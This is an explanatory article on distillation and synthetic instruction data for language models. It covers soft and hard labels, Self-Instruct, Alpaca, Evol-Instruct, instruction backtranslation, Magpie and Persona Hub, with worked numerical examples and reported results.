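# Training Language Models on Data Written by Stronger Models

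## How one language model learns from another's text

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text and writes by doing this repeatedly. Developers train most language models first on text by people and then, increasingly, on text by other language models. The model that supplies the text is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. The teacher is usually stronger than the student, though it need not be larger. Developers call this practice distillation, and it is now common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists Gemma 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models whose developers used some form of it.

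### Tokens, base models and fine-tuning

Language models work on tokens, which are common words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into these tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, say the main reason for not using whole words is that new words keep appearing however large a collection of text grows, so a fixed list of words would never be complete. With parts of words, a model can build an unfamiliar word out of familiar pieces.

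Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the 2026 draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The program can change the probabilities by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 10, the four tokens are nearly equally likely.

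Training uses the same probabilities. The program has the model predict each token of an existing text from the tokens before it, and records a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss would be 0.82 if the next token were "all" and 2.53 if it were "that". The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its scores, to lower the average loss. A model trained only this way, on a very large amount of text, is called a base model.

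A base model continues text, so it often doesn't answer a request. Jurafsky and Martin reprint two such failures from early work with GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, a model responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity. When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, a model wrote an English sentence in which the dog crossed the road.

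Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by training the base model further on prompts paired with good responses, using the same loss as before. Developers commonly compute the loss on the response alone, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues did in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), so that the model learns to write responses and not prompts. When the collection covers many kinds of request, this is called instruction tuning, and the model also gets better at kinds of request that the collection lacks. Writing good responses by hand takes a lot of work. The multilingual collection Aya includes 204,000 handwritten examples, and Jurafsky and Martin report that this took 3,000 volunteers, fluent speakers of 65 languages.

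In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from supplied responses. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This is mostly how reasoning models learn to write out long working before they answer.

### The teacher's probabilities and the teacher's text

Supervised fine-tuning works the same way no matter who wrote the response, so a teacher model can replace the human writer. Unlike a human writer, the teacher can also provide a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the text.

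These probabilities are known as soft labels. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_j$ for the $j$-th token of a response, $y_{<j}$ for the tokens before it, $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's. The soft-label loss for a response of $J$ tokens, which Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, call word-level distillation, is

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J}\;\sum_{k \in V} q(k \mid x, y_{<j})\,\log p(k \mid x, y_{<j})$$

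where the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary $V$. The student's loss at each position is an average over every possible next token, weighted by the teacher's probabilities.

Hard labels are just the tokens that the teacher wrote. The loss needs no $q$ in it:

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}), \qquad y \text{ written by the teacher}$$

This is the same loss used in supervised fine-tuning. The paper *SODA* (2026) describes it as the standard baseline for distilling closed models. The term "distillation" has widened to include this kind of training. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes the technical sense, in which the student matches the teacher's full distribution, from the everyday sense, in which a weaker model trains on a stronger model's outputs.

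Which signal a developer uses depends largely on their access to the teacher. Soft labels require the teacher's probabilities, and companies that sell access to a model through an interface generally return only its text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as examples. Soft labels are also harder to use when the teacher and student split text into different tokens, because the sum over $V$ assumes a shared vocabulary. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) lists several recent methods for handling this mismatch, but they add complexity. Training on text avoids both problems, because anyone who can query the teacher can collect its text, and the student's own tokenizer then splits it into tokens.

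### Why text can stand in for probabilities

A student that sees only text misses less of what it could learn from the teacher than one might think, as a small example shows. Suppose the text so far is "The soup is" and the vocabulary has three tokens.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Loss if the teacher writes this token | Teacher's probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
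| hot | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.966 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.208 |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.120 |

The soft-label loss is the sum of the last column, about 1.29. With hard labels, the student trains on one token sampled from the teacher, and its loss is 1.61 for "hot", 0.69 for "good" or 1.20 for "cold". The teacher writes these tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so over many draws the hard-label loss averages 0.6 × 1.61 + 0.3 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 1.20, which is also about 1.29.

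The corrections to the student also agree on average, and they matter more than the loss because they are what training applies. For each token, training pushes the student's score up or down by the target probability minus the student's own. Soft labels push "hot" up by 0.4 and the other two down by 0.2 each. A draw of "hot" pushes "hot" up by 0.8, "good" down by 0.5 and "cold" down by 0.3. A draw of "good" pushes "hot" down by 0.2, "good" up by 0.5 and "cold" down by 0.3. The average over the three possible draws, weighted by how often each occurs, is again +0.4, −0.2 and −0.2. Text therefore carries the same signal as the probabilities, with more noise. The loss from a single draw is typically about 0.4 away from 1.29, and the average loss over a hundred draws is about 0.04 away.

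The same student distribution also minimizes both losses. Lambert splits the soft-label loss into the teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. In the example these are roughly 0.90 and 0.40. The student can't change the teacher's entropy, so training can reduce only the 0.40, which reaches zero exactly when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

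The same argument applies to a whole response, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. On average, a student that trains on the teacher's responses gets the same signal as one that trains on the teacher's soft labels at every position in those responses.

The teacher has to write by plain sampling at a temperature of 1 for the student to learn its actual probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the teacher's probabilities in the example become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, the average loss becomes 1.42, and the student learns to imitate a more predictable teacher than the real one. If the teacher always writes its most probable token, the student learns to predict only "hot" in the example. The student also gets few draws from each context, because developers often collect only one response to a prompt and the same context hardly ever recurs after the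 first few tokens. Any averaging happens because the student uses the same weights for every context, which partly pools draws from similar ones.

### From handwritten digits to translation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the name "distillation" and made the case for soft labels in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, crediting Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the method. They wanted a small network that could do the work of a large one, or of several networks combined, with less computation. They argued that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. A classifier may give a picture of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A student that learns these relative probabilities learns something about how the teacher generalises.

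An example from Hinton and his co-authors shows how much noise hard labels can add. A teacher might give one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and another handwritten 2 the reverse. A student trained only on labels drawn from the teacher would need about a million draws for the first image to see a 3. Even with soft labels, probabilities this small barely affect the loss, so Hinton and his co-authors raised the temperature of both networks during training to increase them.

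A smaller network trained only on the correct labels made 146 errors on the test digits. When it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74, close to the large network's 67. In a further test, the student's training images included no 3s. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after a correction for its general bias against that digit. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

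A student can match the teacher's probability for each of a digit's ten possible labels, but a sentence has too many possible translations to do the same for each one. Kim and Rush noted in a footnote that sampling from the teacher would estimate the sum over all possible translations, but in practice they used a cruder method. They ran beam search, which keeps several candidate translations going and returns the most probable one it finds, and trained the student on that single output for each source sentence.

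The experiment used English-to-German translation, with a teacher of 221 million parameters and a student of 84 million. BLEU scored each translation by its overlap with a human one. When each model wrote its most probable word at every step, a student trained on human translations scored 14.7. Adding soft labels raised the score to 15.4. A student trained on the teacher's text scored 18.9, which was higher than the teacher's 17.7 under the same conditions but lower than the teacher's 19.5 with beam search.

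Text won by more than it should have if it were only a noisier version of the soft labels. However, the comparison was not quite like for like, because the soft labels in this experiment were computed on human translations, so the student never saw how the teacher would have continued its own sentences. The beam-search text was also narrower than the teacher's real distribution. Kim and Rush think this helped because a small student did not have to use capacity on the whole range of acceptable translations. Their measurements fit that explanation. The student's most probable translation held 16.9% of its total probability on average, compared with 0.9% for the student trained on human text. Although the student translated better, its perplexity on the human translations, a measure of how badly it predicted them, rose from 8.2 to 22.7.

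Those were small networks of a type that developers now rarely use for language models, and their exact scores are of historical interest, but the basic method is still in use. Teachers now mostly generate text by sampling, because beam search suits tightly constrained tasks like translation better than open-ended ones. The student then trains on that text by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In a newer alternative, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

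### Prompt, reasoning and answer

A teacher can write up to three parts of a training example: the prompt, the answer, and the reasoning that leads from one to the other. For example, if the prompt is "A train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?", the answer is "16:15". For the reasoning, the teacher might write that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, that an hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and that another 35 minutes makes it 16:15.

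If the example contains only the prompt and the answer, the loss covers just the few tokens of "16:15", and the student has to learn to produce them directly from the question. If the example also includes the reasoning, the loss covers every step of that too. The student then learns to write out such reasoning itself, and it can use its own intermediate results when it produces the answer.

Training normally computes no loss on the prompts, but they still matter a great deal because they determine which of the teacher's abilities appear in the data. A set of prompts with no arithmetic in it will teach very little arithmetic, however good the teacher is. Prompts can be written by people or by the teacher, and Gudibande and colleagues built datasets of both kinds with ChatGPT as the teacher. For one, they gathered about 90,000 conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, and kept around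 50,000 after removing duplicates and non-English ones. In these, people had written the prompts and ChatGPT had written only the answers. For another, they started from ten question-and-answer pairs about facts in Wikipedia, showed ChatGPT five of them at a time, and had it write 6,000 similar pairs.

The main methods for making such data differ in which of these parts they generate. In Self-Instruct, a model starts from human-written examples, called seed tasks, writes new prompts, and then answers them. Persona prompting gives the teacher a short description of a person to write as or for, mostly to get more varied prompts. Orca takes its prompts from an existing collection and has the teacher explain each answer in a few steps. Datasets drawn from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 keep the full working, including false starts.

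## Instructions that a model writes for itself

In 2022, instruction tuning still depended heavily on human work. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3, on annotators' answers and private data from its users. Most public collections recast existing research datasets as instructions, so they leaned towards the tasks that researchers study. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) instead had GPT-3 write a collection, and then trained GPT-3 on it. The model was the original GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. It could barely follow an instruction but could continue a pattern, so Self-Instruct turned each request into a pattern for it to continue.

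### From 175 tasks to 52,445

Wang and colleagues, with others in their laboratory, wrote 175 seed tasks by hand. Each has an instruction and one instance, which is an input (if the task needs one) and the correct output. These tasks form the starting pool, which grows as the method runs.

To get new instructions, a program draws eight from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and lists them as Task 1 to Task 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". The prompt ends with "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continues the list. The two generated instructions add variety, since without them every prompt would draw on the same 175 human-written tasks.

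The program then has GPT-3 label each new instruction as a classification task or not. A classification task is one with a small, fixed set of possible answers. The prompt contains 31 seed instructions, each followed by "Yes" or "No", and then the new instruction.

That label determines how GPT-3 writes the instance. For most tasks, it writes the input first and then the output, after seeing other tasks completed in the same order. This order tends to produce lopsided data for classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a grammatical sentence as the input, so almost every instance would have had the same label. For classification tasks, GPT-3 therefore writes the possible labels first and then an input to fit each one. If the task is to spot promotional emails, it writes one email under "Promotion" and another under "Not Promotion". This evens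 out the labels as long as the inputs fit them, although Wang and colleagues still list unbalanced labels among the method's weaknesses.

The last step is filtering. A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share. It uses their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form, for texts $a$ and $b$ with $|a|$ and $|b|$ words, the score is

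$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}$$

which is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common. Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, which the model can't handle, as well as duplicate instances, instances that give different outputs for the same input, and outputs that merely repeat the input. None of these rules checks whether an output is correct.

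### One instruction in the loop

GPT-3 wrote the instruction "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels." One of the seed tasks is "Find out the toxic word or phrase in the sentence." Both contain "find", "out" and "word", but "word" comes before "find out" in the first and after it in the second, so the longest common subsequence is "find out". The instructions have 12 and 10 words, so their ROUGE-L score is 2 × 2 / (12 + 10), or about 0.18. This is well below the limit of 0.7, and the new instruction passes if it also scores below the limit against everything else in the pool.

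This task suits the input-first order because a word's length and vowel count don't come from a short list of labels. GPT-3 generated "hello" as the input and, correctly, "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2" as the output. In training, the instruction and the input make up the prompt, and the output is the response. Once the instruction is in the pool, it can also appear as one of the two generated examples in a later prompt.

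The filter would reject a close copy of this instruction, such as "Given a word, find out its number of letters," which scores 0.76 against it. But "How long is this word, and how many vowels does it have?" would pass with a score of only 0.25, even though it describes exactly the same task. The 0.7 limit therefore guarantees some variety in wording but much less in content.

### The yield and its errors

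The loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances and cost about $600 in OpenAI fees. Instructions averaged 16 words and outputs 19, and about 44% of the instances had no separate input.

One of the authors then checked a random sample of 200 instructions, each with one instance. Of these, 92% described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input and 58% had a correct output. Only 54% were right in every part. One flawed example lists five numbers for each of six job candidates. Its instruction is to identify the one with the highest salary, and its output is "Highest salary". In another, the instruction is "What is your salary?" and the output is a few lines of Python.

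The check was also fairly lenient, so the true share of good examples may be somewhat lower than 54%. One example marked as valid throughout explains how to tie shoelaces by wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the end.

### The test on unseen tasks

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on these data and tested it on 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a human-built collection, with 100 instances of each task. They gave the model only the task description and the input. The score is again ROUGE-L, now computed between the model's answer and the reference answer and multiplied by 100.

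| Model | Instruction data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 6.8 |
| T5-LM, a base model with 11 billion parameters | None | 25.7 |
| GPT-3 | 50,000 examples from the human-built T0 data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 | Its own Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | OpenAI's user data and human annotations | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 | 50,000 examples from the training tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
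| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct data and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

Training GPT-3 on its own data raised its score by 33 points, to within a point of InstructGPT-001, OpenAI's first tuned version of the model. GPT-3 scored higher with its own data than with the T0 data, but lower than with training tasks from the same collection as the test, which share the test's style and format.

The gain overstates how much GPT-3 learned about the tasks. T5-LM, which has a sixteenth of the parameters and also had no instruction tuning, scored almost four times as high as the original GPT-3. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not know when to stop. Under ROUGE-L, a perfect five-word answer followed by 95 stray words scores less than 10 out of 100. A good part of the 33-point gain probably came from learning to answer and then stop.

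A second test relied less on matching words. The researchers wrote 252 new instructions that users might give, about topics such as email, social media and programming, and rated the answers themselves without knowing which model had written them. The self-trained GPT-3 gave acceptable answers, including those with minor errors, 5 percentage points less often than InstructGPT-001, but much more often than GPT-3 trained on either human-built collection. InstructGPT-002 and 003 were clearly better than all of these. The models are now outdated, but the comparison showed that a base model could write much of its own instruction data.

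### Why flawed data still helped

An example with a wrong answer can still show the model what an answer looks like. Most of the flawed examples had the right format or were partly correct, which Wang and colleagues think is why they were useful. If the model mainly needs to learn to respond to an instruction and then stop, the example about job candidates teaches that almost as well as a correct one.

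The effect of adding more data fits this explanation. On Super-NaturalInstructions, performance levelled off after only hundreds of instructions, far too few to teach the content of 119 unseen tasks. On the 252 user-style instructions, it kept rising until about 16,000, so the model had more to learn for these than format. Correct answers also mattered, since GPT-3's results on the user-style instructions improved by 10% when it was trained on outputs that InstructGPT-003 had rewritten.

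In an experiment from the same month, using a weaker model to write the answers hurt the student far more than using it to write the tasks. Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, varied which model wrote the tasks and which wrote the answers, then trained an 11-billion-parameter T5-LM on 2,000 examples from each combination. The student scored 48.7 on a validation set from Super-NaturalInstructions when InstructGPT-002 wrote both, 44.2 when the original GPT-3 wrote the tasks and InstructGPT-002 wrote the answers, and 4.1 when GPT-3 wrote both.

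GPT-3 also wrote both parts in Self-Instruct, and the results probably differ because of how the answers ended. In this experiment, GPT-3's answers often began correctly and then became repetitive, and the student learned to do the same. In Self-Instruct, the program gave GPT-3 complete examples first and cut off its text as soon as it began another task. Many of those answers were wrong, but they generally stopped in the right place.

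*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) replaced the instructions in LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with strings that look like nonsense to people but that models can still interpret. Models trained on this version did nearly as well as models trained on the original, winning 48.82% of comparisons against them with GPT-4o as the judge. Models trained with random or empty instructions did much worse. A badly garbled instruction can therefore still be useful if it carries enough information for the model to connect it to the answer.

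### When the teacher is the student

In ordinary distillation, the student moves towards the probabilities of a different model. In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 is both teacher and student, so it isn't obvious why training should change anything. If GPT-3 had answered each prompt by plain sampling and then trained on the same prompt with that answer, the corrections would have averaged out to zero, because the student and teacher would already have had the same probabilities.

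GPT-3 did not write the answers under the conditions in which it later trained on them, however. While it wrote, its prompt included worked examples of other tasks. In training those examples were gone. Write $p_0$ for the original GPT-3, $e$ for the worked examples, $x$ for an instruction with its input, and $y$ for the answer. Leaving aside the filter and the settings used to generate text, the student learns

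$$p(y \mid x) \approx p_0(y \mid e, x)$$

The model learns to behave without the examples roughly as it already behaved with them, which researchers call context distillation. This suggests another reason why the errors did little harm: GPT-3 would have made most of them anyway. By the same reasoning, the model can get better at using the knowledge it already has, but it has no source of new knowledge.

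*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used the same mechanism to shape the answers as well as elicit them. Its method, Self-Align, begins with prompts made by Self-Instruct, plus others on topics that a model with fixed knowledge is likely to get wrong, such as future events. The base model LLaMA-65B answers each one with 16 written principles and five worked examples in its prompt. In the examples, the assistant first writes which principles apply. When asked who is president in 2025, for instance, it writes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that it should be candid about this.

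The same model then trains on the prompts and final answers, without the principles, examples or notes. This makes every later prompt more than 1,700 tokens shorter. Sun and colleagues found that the trained model did better on their benchmarks than the original model with the principles in its prompt. Its answers were often too short, so they added a round in which they prompted the model to write at length and then trained it on those answers. In total, people supplied fewer than 300 lines of text.

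### Alpaca and the move to a stronger teacher

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) kept the 175 seed tasks and a simplified version of the loop, but used a different model to write the data. The teacher was text-davinci-003, which Wang and colleagues call InstructGPT-003, and the student was Meta's base model LLaMA 7B. This made the method distillation in the usual sense. The student could benefit from the annotation and training that OpenAI had put into the teacher, without anyone having to repeat that work.

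Alpaca's 52,000 training examples cost less than $500, and training took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to the teacher's 89. Taori and colleagues were surprised by this and cautioned that the evaluation was small. Alpaca also made things up more often than other models, including its teacher. For example, one of its answers gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma. A quick comparison of answers is a poor measure of factual knowledge, and later work found that much of what models trained this way pick up is their teacher's style.

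*Unnatural Instructions* had already used this kind of distillation, with InstructGPT-002 as the teacher. Honovich and colleagues needed only 15 human-written examples, in five sets of three. The model saw one set and wrote a fourth example. It generated the task with some randomness, for variety, and then the answer with none, for accuracy. This gave 68,478 examples, and rewording the instructions increased the total to 240,670. In a sample of 200, 56.5% were correct, an error rate close to that of Self-Instruct even though the teacher was tuned.

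Honovich and colleagues also compared their generated data directly with human-built data, which Taori and colleagues did not do. They trained two copies of T5-LM in the same way, one on 64,000 generated examples and one on 64,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. The model trained on human-built data scored higher on the Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks, 54.0 to 51.9. The model trained on generated data scored higher on LMentry, a test of basic language skills, 42.0 to 34.6, and narrowly higher on a set of reasoning tasks held out from T0. On a set of hard problems, it led 16.0 to 10.2 in the original format, but the two models were level when the problems were posed as questions. Adding the reworded instructions to the generated data raised the LMentry score to 50.7 but lowered the Super-NaturalInstructions score to 49.3. The more varied wording helped the student with unfamiliar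 formats but made it somewhat worse on the one it had practised. Honovich and colleagues put the cost of a generated example at one or two cents, compared with at least 50 cents for a human-written one.

### Making the instructions harder

Both the original loop and Alpaca's version tend to produce short, easy tasks. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites existing instructions. Five of its six prompts make an instruction harder by adding a constraint, widening or deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding material such as a table or code. The sixth produces a new instruction in the same field but on a rarer subject. For example, the word-length task above might become one that also requires the vowels in alphabetical order, and then one that supplies a list of words and requires a table.

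Each rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words, because a jump to very complex instructions would hurt the student's performance on ordinary ones. A rewrite fails if ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing, if it copies phrases from the rewriting prompt, or if the answer contains no real words. It also fails if the answer is under 80 words and includes "sorry", a sign that the model could not handle the instruction. When a rewrite fails, the original instruction goes back for another try in the next round. Four rounds of rewriting by ChatGPT expanded Alpaca's 52,000 instructions to 250,000.

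To test the method, the WizardLM team trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of these examples and compared it with Vicuna, the same base model trained on 70,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote the answers in both datasets, so the comparison mostly tests the prompts. Ten annotators preferred WizardLM, by 12.4 percentage points on the team's own test set and 3.8 on Vicuna's. The second figure is more reliable because the team built its own test set to include more hard instructions.

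The annotators also preferred WizardLM, the student, to ChatGPT, its teacher, on the hardest instructions (42.9% to 35.0%), but GPT-4 rated ChatGPT higher on the same kind of instruction. *WizardLM* attributes the disagreement partly to people's liking for tidy formatting, and also reports that the student was clearly worse than ChatGPT at code, maths and reasoning. Harder prompts seem to have drawn more useful answers from the teacher, but the annotators' preference is weak evidence that the student surpassed it.

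### Writing instructions for existing text

Instruction backtranslation reverses the usual direction by having the model write questions for answers that people have already written. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) assumed that some passages on the web would be good answers if paired with the right question. For example, a recipe for lentil soup could answer the question "How do I make lentil soup?"

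Li and colleagues began with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. They trained one copy of LLaMA on these pairs to predict the instruction from the answer, and used it to write instructions for 502,133 web passages. A second copy, trained on the same pairs in the normal direction, scored each new pair out of five. They trained a new model on the highest-scoring pairs and the original 3,200, used that model to score the candidates again, and repeated the training. The final selection kept the 41,821 pairs, about 8%, that scored at least 4.5.

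Without this selection, performance did not improve however much data they used. The tolerance for errors seen in Self-Instruct therefore has a limit. GPT-3's wrong answers were usually still attempts at an answer, whereas a random web passage may not answer anything. With selection, performance improved steadily as the data grew, even though the model was not very precise at picking out good pairs. The selected pairs worked best when combined with the human-written ones, which were closer to how an assistant should answer.

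The loss covers only the answers, so the student learns to reproduce human writing, and the model's own text serves only as prompts. With GPT-4 as judge, the 33-billion-parameter version won 79.84% of comparisons against text-davinci-003. That was better than any other LLaMA model of its size that did not use a stronger teacher, but Vicuna 33B, which learned from ChatGPT's answers, won 88.99%. Li and colleagues also measured how quickly the win rate rose with the logarithm of the number of examples. The slope was 1.99 for Alpaca's data and 5.40 for a version with answers by GPT-4, which again shows how much performance depends on who writes the answers.

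### Prompts from an almost empty input

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates instructions without seed tasks or source texts. Instruction-tuned models are trained on conversations in a fixed layout, with markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. *Magpie* gives such a model only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because the model continues text, it writes a plausible user message. *Magpie* then gives the model that message in the normal way and records its answer.

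This works even for models that never trained directly on writing users' messages, because their developers computed no loss on those messages in instruction tuning. Xu and colleagues suggest that such models retain some memory of what users' messages look like, but leave the question open. They generated four million examples with two versions of Llama 3. The smaller version cost about 12 cents per thousand examples and the larger $1.10.

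The Magpie paper also compares its method with Self-Instruct, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write 100,000 examples by each method. The researchers trained the Llama 3 8B base model on each set and had a GPT model compare its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. The student trained on Magpie data won 20.17% of the time, and the one trained on Self-Instruct data won 7.21%. Self-Instruct needs seed tasks to work, and the instructions it produced mostly followed the patterns of those tasks, which limited their variety.

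With 300,000 selected examples from the larger Llama 3, the student reached a win rate of 25.08%, above the 22.92% of Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which trained on more than 10 million. Magpie still depended on those 10 million examples, because its teachers had already gone through Meta's instruction tuning. The choice of teacher for the answers also mattered. When Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered the prompts written by the smaller Llama, the student's win rate dropped from 22.66% to 15.01%. That is a loss of about a third, though Xu and colleagues call it slight and conclude that the method depends little on which model answers.

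The prompts also reflect the teacher's predictions of what users would ask. More than half were requests for information, and few required reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student trained on the 300,000 examples scored 47.92%, compared with 71.72% for Meta's model. Xu and colleagues generated a further 150,000 examples on maths, code and reasoning by putting a line before the user's turn that described the assistant as a specialist in the field. Adding these examples raised the student's score to 63.08%.

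### What current recipes keep

Alpaca's use of another model as the teacher has become common. Developers still treat writing prompts and answering them as separate steps, so they can choose a source for each. In datasets of long reasoning, for example, the prompts can come from existing problem collections while a reasoning model writes the answers.

Training a model on its own output has also continued, mostly through reinforcement learning. In maths and code, a program can often check whether the output is correct, whereas Self-Instruct's filter could remove repeated instructions but could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

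Lack of variety remains a problem whenever a model writes the prompts. Self-Instruct relied on mixing its seed tasks, and Evol-Instruct and Magpie each used another source of variation. Persona Hub varies the imagined person behind each prompt, using a large collection of short descriptions of people.

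## Personas as a way to vary the data

Sending a model the same request for a maths problem a million times won't produce a million different problems. If the model always writes its most probable token, every reply is identical. Sampling makes the replies differ, but usually not by much, because models tend to repeat a few patterns. Getting a million varied problems therefore takes close to a million varied prompts.

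*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues at Tencent, 2024) argued that existing methods could not supply enough different prompts. Self-Instruct and similar methods vary the prompt by changing its examples, so the results stay close to the seed tasks. Other methods work through a list of topics, but outside a narrow field nobody can list every topic at every level of detail. The paper proposed adding a persona to the prompt instead. Almost any request to a language model is one that some particular kind of person might make, so a large enough collection of personas should cover almost any use. The team called its collection Persona Hub.

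### From web pages to a billion people

Most of the personas come from web text. A program shows a model a passage and asks who is likely to read it, write it, like it or dislike it. For example, a guideline on giving injections to children leads to a paediatric nurse, and a forum post about mobile games leads to a fan of competitive online games. Detailed passages lead to detailed personas. A page from a linear algebra textbook led to a student who is reviewing linear independence and can already solve the equations involved.

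This step misses people who leave few traces on the web, such as young children and beggars. To include them, the program gives the model an existing persona and asks who has a close relationship with that person. Given the nurse, the model suggests a chronically ill child in her care, a colleague who supports families through treatment, and a sales representative for a drug company. Ge and colleagues ran six rounds of this, based on the idea that six steps of acquaintance connect any two people.

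The last step removes near-duplicates in two passes. The first uses MinHash, a fast way to estimate what fraction of their words two texts share, and drops a persona if its overlap with another is above 0.9. This removes only nearly identical descriptions. If one word changes in a description of 20 different words, the two versions share 19 of 21 words (0.905) and one is dropped, but if two words change, they share 18 of 22 (0.82) and both stay. The second pass compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and removes personas with a similarity above 0.9, which catches some paraphrases. After both passes, 1,015,863,523 personas remained, each a sentence or two long.

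### One persona, three tasks

To use a persona, a developer adds it to an ordinary request, such as "Create a math problem with the following persona". One of the personas in the paper is a driver for a moving company, and it produced three quite different tasks:

- **A maths problem.** A driver has to make deliveries 50, 70 and 80 miles away. His truck holds 15 gallons of fuel and uses one every 20 miles. Will he have to stop for more? (The trip is 200 miles and takes 10 gallons, so he won't if he starts with a full tank.)
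- **A logic puzzle.** A couch must go into the truck first and lie flat, a bookshelf must stay upright, and a dining table must go in last. In what order should the driver load them?
- **A user request.** Someone asks for step-by-step instructions for getting a grand piano from a third-floor apartment to the ground floor without damage.

Changing the persona can also change the mathematics. Given a chemist, the model wrote a problem about how long a compound takes to decay to a quarter of its concentration, which needs logarithms. Given a musician, it wrote a problem about the period of a signal made of two sine waves, at 440 and 660 cycles per second, which needs the highest common factor of the two frequencies. But a persona can also change little more than the setting. Given a linguist, the model wrote a problem about 100 conversations, of which 60 contain "How are you?", 45 contain "Thank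 you" and 20 contain both, but the mathematics would be the same if the problem were about tea and coffee drinkers.

A persona also doesn't guarantee a good task. The answer to the logic puzzle about the truck is practically stated in the puzzle, since only the bookshelf is left for the middle. The musician's logic puzzle is impossible because it has five speakers equally spaced around a circle, with one directly opposite another, which can't happen with an odd number.

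### A large gain with no control

Maths was the only use of personas that Ge and colleagues tested by training a model. GPT-4 wrote one problem for each of 1.09 million personas, with no examples in the prompt, and GPT-4o wrote the solutions. Ge and colleagues set aside 20,000 problems and trained the 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen2-7B on the other 1.07 million. The trained model solved 64.9% of the test problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, while GPT-4o solved 76.6%. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the general-purpose tuned version of the same base model, solved 49.6%, though that figure may come from a different way of marking answers. All of these models are now outdated, but 64.9% was about the level of an early version of GPT-4 Turbo.

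Two maths experts checked 200 of the harder problems and found 193 (96.5%) to be valid. They did not check the solutions, which seem to have been much less reliable. For the 20,000 problems set aside, the team had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo write two more solutions to each problem, and kept the problem only if at least two of the three solutions agreed. Only 11,600 passed. Some of the rest may be proofs or other problems with no single answer to compare, but the training problems did not go through this filter, so many of their solutions are probably wrong. As with Self-Instruct, the student still improved a great deal.

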